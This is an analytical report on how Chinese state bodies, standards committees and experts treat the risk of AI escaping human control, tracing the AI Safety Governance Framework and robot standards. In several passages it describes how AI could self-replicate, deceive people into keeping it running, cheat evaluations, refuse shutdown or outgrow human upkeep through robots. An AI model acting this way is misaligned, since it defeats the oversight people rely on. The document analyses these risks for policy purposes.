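# Chinese official and expert positions on risks from autonomous and embodied AI

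## Who speaks for China on AI risk, and with what authority

Chinese state bodies have called since at least 2021 for artificial intelligence to stay under human control, and Chinese scientists and security analysts have warned that it might not. Over the same years, Chinese ministries have promoted the mass production of robots, which give AI systems a way to act in the physical world. These positions come from different offices, in texts that range from binding on every company in the country to binding on nobody. Whether China's position overlaps enough with Western ones to support an agreement on autonomous machines therefore depends partly on who wrote a given text and what it requires.

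### What the warnings are about

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposed three degrees of it in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025): deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. These distinctions also help in reading Chinese texts, because an official who asks for an emergency stop may be thinking of a malfunctioning warehouse robot or of a system that nobody could ever switch off again.

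Autonomous replication means that an AI system makes working copies of itself without human approval or help. It is one way people could lose control of AI, because switching off one machine does not stop copies running elsewhere. Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a physical machine such as a robot, vehicle or drone. Autonomous physical capability is the ability of AI-run machines to move, build, repair or fight without human involvement, and at the extreme to run factories that make more such machines. A robot that needs constant help from a technician is embodied AI but has little autonomous physical capability.

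The physical side matters because AI systems depend on people for their upkeep. A model runs on chips that need electricity and cooling, and people run the power stations, make and replace the chips, and repair equipment that breaks. Even a system that had copied itself onto many computers and ignored every command would keep running only as long as people maintained the hardware. They could stop, though doing so might be slow and ruinously expensive.

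Robots could weaken that dependence in steps. Machines that replace failed parts in a data centre reduce the number of people whose refusal would matter. Machines that also run mines and power plants reduce it further, and a chain of factories that made robots, chips and generators without human labour would end the dependence. The *Playbook* proposes to manage the danger through factors outside the model: the deployment context, the permissions people give the system, and its "affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. A robot body adds greatly to the affordances of any model.

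This argument has limits, because people can withhold their labour only if they notice the problem and agree about it, and an AI system might persuade, pay or deceive enough of them to keep the power on. It could also do grave harm through computer networks long before its dependence on people for repairs mattered. On the other hand, robots also need long supply chains, and a country can own many robots without having any that can build another. The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of how much AI still depends on people. A better measure is how much of the supply chain, from mining to electricity, runs without them.

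### The regulators and the ministries

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads rulemaking and enforcement on AI, according to *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The CAC is both a state and a Party organ, and also serves as the Office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, as the Georgetown University think tank CSET notes in *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, its translation of a Chinese government guide. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). The rules reflect this background. Sheehan and Singer (2025) judge in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI regulations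 so far.

Two bodies under the CAC do much of its technical work. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafts many of China's AI standards, and CNCERT is the national computer emergency response centre. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, reports in *AI Safety in China* that the two bodies jointly published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and that it had reached its third version by September 2026. TC260 has also set up a working group solely for AI safety. In *AI Safety in China #26*, Concordia interprets this as a sign that AI safety is becoming a higher priority.

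The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whose job is to develop the industry, is mainly responsible for robots. Its standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI includes the chairman of the robot maker Unitree and a vice president of its rival UBTECH, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT sets up standardization committee for humanoid robots* (2025). The ministry's deputy head said the committee would strengthen China's international competitiveness. It is normal for manufacturers to help write technical standards, but the ministry that decides how safe robots must be also has an interest in increasing their sales. MIIT also has its own safety tester, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which evaluates AI models.

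The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) oversees national ethics guidelines and research policy, and its vice ministers have represented China at summits abroad. But it is not the only body that sets ethics rules. MIIT and nine other institutions issued the ethics review measures of April 2026, according to Concordia's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China in international talks. At home, according to Asia Society's briefing, the ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the CAC, MIIT, the police or the army. The Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and threats to the state, has more power and is much harder to observe from outside.

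In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a framework for managing risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The laboratory can test models but has no authority over other developers. In a briefing, Asia Society calls this split the "expertise-authority gap". Those who understand the models best lack the power to regulate them, and no Chinese body with power across the field specialises in evaluating frontier risk. Asia Society finds much the same gap in Washington.

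### CnAISDA, a network presented as an institute

Foreign officials looking for a Chinese counterpart usually find the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. By then, Britain, the United States and others had set up AI safety institutes and linked them in a network that left China out, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Tsinghua University reports that Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of these institutes.

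CnAISDA is comparable to foreign AI safety institutes in its diplomatic role, but in little else. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the fullest study, found no dedicated staff, research team or budget. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website existed only in English. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Several members test models, but the network itself does not. Its tie to the government is also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry gave it.

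CnAISDA's standing comes from the people involved in it. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. They can get officials in Beijing to listen, but they cannot commit the government to anything, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes obstacles to turning CnAISDA's ambition into influence.

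### Documents ranked by force

Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk by a member of Concordia's staff, sorts Chinese policy into layers from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Extended to the looser texts that matter for AI risk, the order runs roughly like this:

1. **Law**, with the binding measures that ministries issue under it. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but Concordia, in *AI Safety in China #23*, reads it as a policy signal that puts no new duties on developers. A comprehensive AI law came off the legislative agenda for 2025, as China Briefing notes.
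2. **Mandatory national standard.** Products must meet it before anyone may make or sell them. One on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.
3. **Recommended standard**, marked GB/T. Companies may ignore it on paper. In practice, China Briefing explains, regulators often use it as the benchmark for compliance with binding law.
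4. **Technical document.** This is non-binding guidance from a standards committee, which may later become a standard or a rule. The AI Safety Governance Framework belongs here.
5. **Ethics guideline.** TC260 published one on AI applications in May 2026 that creates no new rules, as SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) makes plain.
6. **Diplomatic initiative.** An example is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which sets out what China wants from other states and puts no duty on a Chinese developer.
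7. **Signed expert statement.** It commits the signatories, and only morally.
8. **Personal commentary**, such as an op-ed or a conference speech.

Lower-ranking documents can quickly gain practical force. In 2023 the CAC and other departments ordered providers of generative AI to undergo security assessments, but left the procedure vague. TC260 filled the gap with a detailed technical document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It required companies to blacklist any source of training data with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The document had no legal force, but companies that needed to pass the assessment had strong reason to follow it. TC260 has since drafted a formal standard for generative AI, which CSET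 has also translated.

Readers also can't tell a document's rank from the word "ethics" in its title. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that MIIT sought comments in late 2026 on a plan for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. At that point it was only a proposal to develop a standard, so it bound no one.

Party documents are not law, but ministries take direction from them. In July 2024 the Party's leadership called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered potentially significant. The decision did not specify which risks it meant. Singer and colleagues found that the official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but not the controllability of large models, which a provincial official raised in an op-ed.

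### One word for safety and security

Part of that vagueness comes from the language. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (preventing accidents and unintended behaviour) and security (protecting against attackers and enemies of the state). English has no single word for both, so translations differ. SESEC calls the TC260 guideline of May 2026 an "Ethics-Safety" document in English, while Lexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) uses "security" for the draft of the same text. The newsletter ChinAI uses "safety/security". Tsinghua's account of Xue's remarks describes CnAISDA as pooling China's strengths in "AI development and security" and, in the next sentence, as the equivalent of a "Safety Institute".

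An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated Chinese policy text may think of systems that escape human control, when the drafters meant censorship, data leaks or hacking. Readers can usually tell which meaning was intended from the risks the document lists or the office that issued it, but not from the title alone.

CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest this may reflect an effort to stress safety abroad and development at home.

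### Where each kind of evidence is weak

Official frameworks come from bodies with real power, but they may be written for foreign readers. TC260 and CNCERT issued the first two versions of their framework with official English translations and linked the first to the Global AI Governance Initiative. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judge that the second version was meant mainly for a domestic audience, because it came out at China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and because the first version had already led to Chinese standards. The release venue and any resulting standards are sensible tests of the intended audience for any official text.

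Robot rules and production targets show how ministries use their authority, and actions are harder to fake than statements of concern. But these rules and targets reveal little about why ministries adopted them. A ministry may require an off-switch to protect workers from injury, without considering that a system might resist being turned off. Laboratory tests record only how a model behaved under conditions that researchers set up, and findings by researchers in Shanghai do not show what officials in Beijing think.

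Joint statements by scientists come from people who chose to sign, often at meetings convened for the purpose, and none of the signatories has the authority to negotiate. The diplomatic record carries authority, but diplomats negotiate the wording until both sides accept it, which tends to favour phrases that commit nobody to anything. Survey results depend on who answers and how freely they feel able to speak. Readers often cannot tell whether a commentary's author has official backing or is merely tolerated by officials.

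Observers disagree about how much experts influence China's leadership. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written in September 2025, held that much of the academic debate seemed to have limited influence on policy. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #24* noted that official summaries of the main sessions at the World Internet Conference, an event close to the CAC, barely mentioned AI, although experts there had discussed frontier risks. Singer and colleagues are more hopeful, pointing to the official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session, which called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi used almost the same formula in Shanghai in July 2026 and said its purpose was to keep AI under human control, according to the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa, *Трябва да гарантираме, че ИИ винаги ще е под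 човешки контрол* (2026). The top leadership has therefore adopted this language. It is plausible that the experts were its source, but the public record does not establish this.

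## Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Frameworks of 2024 and 2025

TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since. The non-binding document lists the risks of AI, matches them to technical remedies and proposes policies. The 2024 version listed loss of control last among many risks. The 2025 version includes preventing it among the framework's governing principles.

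### The last of 26 risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, training data, and the systems on which AI runs. Application risks come from how AI is used, and the framework divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The two classes have 13 entries each, ranging from biased training data to "cognitive warfare". The inherent risks include foreign export restrictions that could cut off supplies of chips and software. Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, which may help explain why the framework lists these restrictions alongside software flaws.

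The last of the 26 entries, 3.2.4(c), is a single sentence about AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future". The framework says that AI might acquire external resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. Six months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing had already included autonomous replication and power-seeking among their red lines.

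A laboratory can test for some of the behaviours in the entry, such as a model copying itself to another machine or obtaining computing power that nobody gave it. There is no accepted test for self-awareness, and a system could do everything else on the list without it. Listing it with the others makes the whole entry easier to dismiss as science fiction. The entry also gives no mechanism, no date beyond "the future", and no indication of which behaviour should prompt someone to intervene.

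The entry comes last under ethical risks, after discrimination and changes to the "traditional social order", such as new attitudes to employment, fertility and education. The framework does not claim to rank the risks, so this position does not prove that the risk was considered the least important. But it is the only entry in the list whose title places the danger in the future.

Version 1.0 also uses "loss of control" in a more ordinary sense. Entry 3.2.2(a), on AI in finance, energy, traffic and similar fields, lists loss of control through improper use or outside attack alongside interruptions and declining performance. A self-driving car that stopped responding to its driver would fit there. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), helps explain the two uses. It found no established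 definition of AI loss of control in Chinese literature, and it distinguished between a thing no longer working according to rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. The owner of a faulty car can still have it towed away, but entry 3.2.4(c) concerns systems that people may no longer be able to take out of service.

### What version 1.0 proposed to do about it

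The table of risks and countermeasures at the end of version 1.0 lists only one technical measure against uncontrollable AI, 4.2.4(b). It calls for efficient emergency management and control in AI systems that serve key sectors, defined as government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health. This is a sensible precaution for a hospital or a power grid, but it would do little about a model that copied itself out of a developer's laboratory, because the laboratory may not belong to a key sector and the controls would not reach the copies.

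The table is only a rough guide to the drafters' thinking, though. It matches the failures of self-driving cars and diagnostic AI with a measure for tracing end uses such as the manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which cannot have been meant as the main remedy for a bad diagnosis. Some provisions omitted from the table also bear on control. Under these, developers should devise reliable alignment algorithms (methods for making a system's behaviour match human values), make sure that commercial products can revert to earlier versions, and test models in sandboxes (closed environments for trying out software). But none of these provisions calls for testing for the behaviours named in entry 3.2.4(c).

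The most demanding proposal, in paragraph 5.1, is that China register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" have reached a certain threshold, as well as systems in specific industries, and require them to have safety protections from design to maintenance. Registration would let the authorities know which systems existed and who was responsible for them, though it would not stop a dangerous one. This is the only measure in version 1.0 that depends on how capable a system is and not only on where people use it. TC260 did not set the threshold or say who would keep the register.

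The clearest language on human control applies to users. Under paragraph 6.3(h), users in key areas should supervise AI effectively and make sure that it operates under human authorisation and control. Under paragraph 6.3(i), they should not rely on AI completely for decisions, should record and analyse cases in which people reject its decisions, and should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. A power company could follow this advice now, and keeping a manual fallback would preserve some of the dependence on people described in the previous section. But the advice depends on the system not resisting when people overrule it. If a model were already trying to seize control, its users would be badly placed to stop it, and its developer would have had better chances to do so earlier.

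The official English text of Version 1.0 does not mention robots, other than "social media bots". The physical systems it mentions include self-driving vehicles and weapons, and it recommends training safety specialists in fields that include autonomous driving and brain-computer interfaces. Entry 3.2.4(c) does not mention machines, so it leaves open how a system that had seized control would keep its hardware running.

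### Version 2.0 turns the risk into a principle

TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. According to the official announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, it is a technical document of the committee, and CNCERT, the computer emergency centre, organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance. In the China Daily report *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, Jiang (2025) writes that the preface attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including powerful reasoning models and small open-source models that made AI much easier to deploy.

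Version 1.0 had four principles, on prudence, agile governance, the joint use of technology and management, and international openness. Version 2.0 added one on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary that the new principle is meant to keep AI firmly under human control and to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

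Version 2.0 also moved the passage on AI that fights humans for control into a new class of derivative risks, which later official English also calls "secondary". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the class as the broader effects of large-scale AI adoption on society and the environment, such as lost jobs, pressure on energy supplies and threats to education and innovation. (Geopolitechs says version 1.0 has the same class, but the text of 1.0 does not contain it.) In Jiang's translation of the passage, the possibility of sudden "leaps" in intelligence "cannot be excluded", and the behaviours that follow are the same as in 2024: resource acquisition, self-replication, self-awareness and power-seeking.

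The main addition is the reference to sudden leaps in capability. If capabilities rise gradually, regulators can tighten the rules as early signs appear. After a sudden leap they may not have time, so safeguards would need to be in place beforehand. Loss of control still fits awkwardly in the new class, because unemployment and strained electricity grids are side effects of mass adoption, while a model could escape from a laboratory before anyone had adopted it.

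Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" for a different risk, which could mislead a reader who searches the English text for the phrase. It warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The concern is that extremists could obtain weapons knowledge by misusing an AI system that works as designed.

### Circuit breakers and one-click control

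Version 2.0 is more specific than its predecessor about how people should keep control. Its appendix lists fundamental principles for trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer report that human control comes first. The drafters called for a human control system at critical stages of AI systems, so that people keep the final decision-making authority. Jiang writes that the appendix "mandates" both human control and value alignment, but that word is too strong for an appendix to a non-binding document.

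For extreme situations, the drafters suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". A circuit breaker ordinarily trips automatically when something passes a set limit, while one-click control presumably lets a person intervene with a single command. The two could complement each other, because an automatic cut-off works when nobody is watching and a person can react to a danger for which no one set a limit.

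Both depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Someone has to decide in advance which measurements would trip the breaker, and there is no agreed measurement for power-seeking. The command also has to reach every running copy of the system. That is a particular problem in China, where many developers release open-weight models and can't switch off the copies other people download. Version 2.0 warns that criminals could use open models to train "malicious models" and that flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it. Its countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying and which would not let anyone recall a model after release.

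Stopping a robot safely is also a physical problem. A humanoid that loses power while carrying a load may fall on someone nearby, so its emergency stop has to bring it to a safe position before cutting the motors. Stopping a chatbot in the cloud poses no such problem. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report anything in version 2.0 about stopping robots safely, and Jiang and Geopolitechs mention no provisions on robots. Other documents, including the science ministry's robot guidelines, set requirements for robots.

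### Grading a fleet of factory humanoids

Version 1.0 proposed grading AI systems but gave no method. Version 2.0 has grading principles with five levels, which SESEC lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The grade depends on the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application.

Suppose a carmaker puts 300 humanoid robots on its assembly line. They carry parts, fasten bolts and take spoken instructions, and a single AI model from the robots' manufacturer plans their work. The plant's safety manager wants to know the fleet's grade. Each factor could support either a low or a high grade.

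| Factor | Reasons for a low grade | Reasons for a high grade |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | The public never enters the plant | Workers stand within reach of the robots |
| Level of intelligence | Most of the work repeats a few motions | The model plans new tasks from speech |
| Scale of application | 300 machines at one site | The same model runs 50,000 machines elsewhere |

Suppose an assessor rates a fleet as moderate for scenario, major for intelligence and moderate for scale, or 2, 4 and 2 out of 5. If the highest score decides the grade, the risk is major. If the grade is the average, 2.7, which rounds to 3, the risk is considerable. If a high grade requires high scores on every factor, the risk is only moderate. The published accounts of the grading principles give no rule for combining the factors, so all three answers are defensible.

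The unit of measurement matters just as much. If scale means every machine that runs the manufacturer's model, the manager might raise that factor from 2 to 5. The average would then be 3.7, which rounds up to major, although nothing in her plant had changed. A good argument for counting this way is that one faulty software update could affect all 50,000 robots on the same day, but the carmaker controls only its own 300 machines and can hardly be held responsible for the rest.

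None of the three factors directly measures autonomous physical capability. If the humanoids learned to replace their own worn joints, and then to assemble new humanoids, the manager might raise the intelligence factor, or she might treat repair as another factory task and leave the grade unchanged. But these abilities would make the robots much less dependent on people, so a grading system meant to catch loss of control through machines would need to account for them.

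The drafters left these details to each sector's regulators, whom they asked to adopt and adapt the system. Sheehan and Singer describe the system as high-level and a little bureaucratic. For factory robots, the regulator would presumably be MIIT, the industry ministry, which also has targets for increasing robot production. MIIT might still grade strictly, since a serious accident would hurt sales, but a vague scale would make lenient grading easy.

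### How Chinese and foreign experts read the second version

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, saw a "major leap" in version 2.0. He argued that its core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control, and that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Jiang notes that his commentary appeared on the CAC's website. The CAC was therefore at least willing to let readers understand the document this way. Wang's laboratory studies frontier risks and gains standing when regulators take them seriously, so he had reason to choose the most ambitious reading.

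Hong made a similar claim in an explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote. He considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates and wrote that it had brought existential risks, such as AI-designed weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable behaviour, into policy considerations. This overstates the novelty, because version 1.0 already included both dangers. The 2025 version gave them more prominence and set out the response in more detail.

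Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and consider how the Party ranks them a key question. They expect control of political content to remain prominent, and they judge that China still gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. But they also think the technical detail on risks and countermeasures may be adding substance to what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety. That seems right for version 2.0, though the detail is thinnest on the risks with the highest stakes. The framework gives developers a fair amount of guidance on labelling AI-generated content but very little on how to detect a model that is seeking power.

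The experts also disagree about the intended audience. Hong presents version 2.0 partly as a message to the world, in which China aligns itself with international norms and offers a "China solution". The official announcement also refers to cross-border governance. Sheehan and Singer consider the document mainly domestic. They add that it lets China lead by example but does not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement. Their view better fits what the text is designed to do, because guidance on grading risks or rolling back a faulty model is most useful to Chinese standards bodies and companies, even if diplomats later use it too.

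Chinese diplomats have cited the framework. On 15 September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun took questions about American researchers who had warned that AI might kill humanity. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026), he called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and pointed to a new version of the framework, released the day before.

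### Version 3.0 adds agents and robots

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the committee organised the drafting under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes, companies and two bodies close to the regulator: the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre.

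TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle on preventing loss of control, the grading principles and the appendix on trustworthy AI. It adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. In the English version, the new appendix is 14 pages long, compared with four for the grading principles and three for trustworthy AI.

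The preface also presents the danger as more immediate, stating that AI is moving from answering questions to executing tasks and that risks are spreading from cyberspace into the physical world as AI becomes more closely connected to it. It describes a self-accelerating trend in which models improve themselves recursively, with each improvement helping to produce the next. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Version 1.0 had no entry on self-improving AI. TC260 still names the innovative development of AI as the first priority in the opening lines of its principles.

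OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary from South Korea, identifies the biggest structural change in version 3.0 of the framework as treating agents and embodied AI as separate application risks. It cites Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who has explained how the document came about. Wen says people used to project data from the real world into the digital one, whereas now an agent's computations in cyberspace carry over into physical society.

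According to OhmyNews, the agent appendix says that operators should give each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person should approve high-risk operations. When operators retire an agent, they should revoke its credentials and stop any processes it has left running. Stopping these processes is closer to a measure against self-replication than anything in version 1.0, although it works only if the operator knows where they are. The commentary also reports that version 3.0 discusses real cases of models that cheated in evaluations and refused commands to shut down, which suggests that its drafters no longer saw uncontrollable behaviour as only a future risk.

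Commentators tend to call each new version the practical one. In 2025 Geopolitechs described version 1.0 as a declaration and version 2.0 as an instruction manual. A year later OhmyNews compared the first two versions to a map and its legend, and called only the third a manual. OhmyNews also lists five-level grading among the additions of 2026, though SESEC had already described the five levels in version 2.0. The framework seems to have become more concrete each year, but claims that a new version is a breakthrough need checking against the previous text.

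### Which parts have gained legal force

Labelling shows how quickly a proposal in the framework can become an obligation. In September 2024, version 1.0 called for explicit and implicit labels on AI-generated content. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the framework in January 2025, and a mandatory labelling standard was in force by that September. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States has with its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Labelling may have become mandatory faster than other proposals would, though, because it serves the CAC's longstanding interest in controlling content and because TC260's members may have begun work on it before it was added to the framework.

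Work on the grading system has moved more slowly. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. If that standard sets thresholds and a rule for combining the three factors, the manager in the example above will have her answer. The revised Cybersecurity Law does not provide that answer because its clause on AI, as Concordia reads it, puts no new duties on developers.

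In January 2026, TC260 also circulated draft general guidelines for the safe use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a technical document that ranks below a standard. The drafters included two large state banks, government data centres for health, education and emergency management, and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Xiaomi. Organisations like these would have to apply any grading system in their own sectors, so their early involvement makes it more likely that they will use one.

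Rules on agents have gone further. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and MIIT issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Developers have to improve their ability to discover, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. The wording suggests an agent that makes a mistake while doing its job, such as deleting the wrong files, rather than a system that seizes power, though an operator would need many of the same tools to deal with either.

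*网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Chinese national engineering centre for industrial security, reports that in July the national standards administration approved the drafting of a mandatory standard on basic safety requirements for agent applications. *The Standard* quotes Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, as saying it would be the first of its kind in the world. The bulletin also reports that on 31 July a spokesman for the economic planner promised to speed up work on an AI Law, which had dropped off the legislative agenda for 2025.

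The policy on agents came out in May and the plan for a mandatory standard in July, so regulators had started on binding rules before TC260 published the framework's appendix on agents in September. This makes the framework a less reliable guide to future law than the labelling example suggests. It also means the framework is not the only evidence of concern about agents within the government.

### What agreement among so many drafters is worth

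*AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reported that "the Chinese government" had drafted version 2.0 with professional institutions, research organisations and leading enterprises. China Daily described version 3.0 similarly. Both descriptions are imprecise, because a standards committee issued these texts and neither the State Council nor a ministry adopted them as policy. If foreign negotiators quote the framework, their Chinese counterparts will probably reply that it is not binding.

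The framework still matters because of who helped write it. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 list Alibaba, Huawei, research laboratories, universities and influential technical bodies close to the government, and OhmyNews reports that 26 organisations were behind version 3.0. Companies that would have to obey any later standard had a chance to object to the passages on AI escaping human control, but those passages stayed in and became more prominent. Chinese engineers and officials can therefore raise the subject at work without seeming eccentric, and a regulator who wants a rule on it can start from agreed language.

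A broad coalition is also a reason for caution. The easiest way to get many organisations to approve a list of risks is to let each add its own, and a list of nearly thirty items commits none of them to action. The 2024 framework did include one demanding proposal, to register systems above a capability threshold, but it did not specify the threshold. The mandatory standard on agents will have legal force, so general language will be harder to rely on. Its drafters will have to decide whether developers must test for self-replication and resistance to shutdown, and whether an agent that controls a robot counts as an agent.

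## What Chinese ministries require of robots, and how many they want built

China's rules for robots are mostly newer than its AI safety frameworks and come from different offices. Between July 2024 and December 2026, a group of Shanghai associations, a standards committee and two ministries published texts on how robots should behave around people and how people should keep control of them. Over the same period, MIIT, the industry ministry behind several of these texts, urged manufacturers to move beyond prototypes, toward an expected output of more than 100,000 humanoids a year.

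A ministry can strictly limit what one machine does, such as how fast it may walk near a person, while doing all it can to increase total capability, meaning how much work AI-run machines can do together without people. Limiting total capability would require separate rules.

### Shanghai's associations write the first guidelines

Five organisations in Shanghai wrote China's first governance guidelines for humanoid robots and released them in July 2024 at the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The five included the Shanghai Law Society, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association and the National and Local Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, according to the South China Morning Post. A vice-president of the law society, who also helped lead the city's expert committee on AI ethics, presented the guidelines. The forum's programme, on the web portal 网易 (NetEase), allotted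 six minutes for the presentation.

Under the guidelines, manufacturers should ensure that their robots "do not threaten human security", according to the news digest OODA Loop. Manufacturers should also set up risk warnings and emergency response systems, and train users to operate the machines lawfully and ethically. The five organisations also wanted a global governance framework and an international think tank for humanoid robots.

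IoT World Today's *Shanghai Publishes First-Ever Humanoid Robot Governance Guidelines* (2024) called Shanghai's guidelines the first governance rules for humanoids anywhere. They are not binding, since the five associations behind them cannot compel manufacturers to follow them. They are more useful as evidence of what lawyers and robot companies in Shanghai thought worth raising in 2024, when few humanoids had left the laboratory.

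### Standards that set minimum abilities

MIIT's standards committee for humanoids and embodied AI released a national standards system at its first annual meeting, held in Beijing on 28 February 2026. The system is a plan for which standards to write and does not itself place requirements on robots. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users worked on it, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). It has six parts: common foundations, computing (including model training and deployment), limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The meeting also produced an initiative on managing the identity of humanoids and another on the industry's safe development, according to *中國首個國家級人形機器人與具身智能標準體系發布* (2026) from the Hong Kong financial service etnet.

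In August MIIT released a draft guide to carry the plan forward. It called for at least 100 key standards by 2028, a method for grading humanoids by capability, unique identifiers, and assessment of their ethical and social effects, as Xinhua reported in *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026). The draft presented the grading method as a way to measure robots, but it could matter a good deal if regulators later attached restrictions to the higher grades.

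China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) lists some of the figures they set. A humanoid should walk at 1 metre per second or faster on flat ground, grasp rigid objects with one arm at least 90% of the time, and update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing centre that led the drafting of the part on motion control, told the newspaper that such figures are a "floor" and not a "ceiling".

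One figure is an upper limit of 0.5 metres per second on a robot's speed near people, about half the pace of a stroll. The newspaper calls this a safety red line but also a recommended maximum. It differs from the red lines in statements signed by AI scientists, which concern what a system must never be able to do.

Standards like these help companies sell robots. Buyers can compare machines, and parts makers can supply many manufacturers through common interfaces. E said that once regulators have set minimum safety requirements, workplace owners can rely on them and let robots in. Some standards are written for particular workplaces. Tang (2026), in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*, reports that MIIT sought comments in July on requirements for humanoids in electrical substations and home appliance factories. Wheeled robots cannot reach about 30% of the inspection points in a substation,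 so people presumably inspect those. If a safety standard helped humanoids take over that work, machines would be doing a small part of the upkeep that AI systems depend on.

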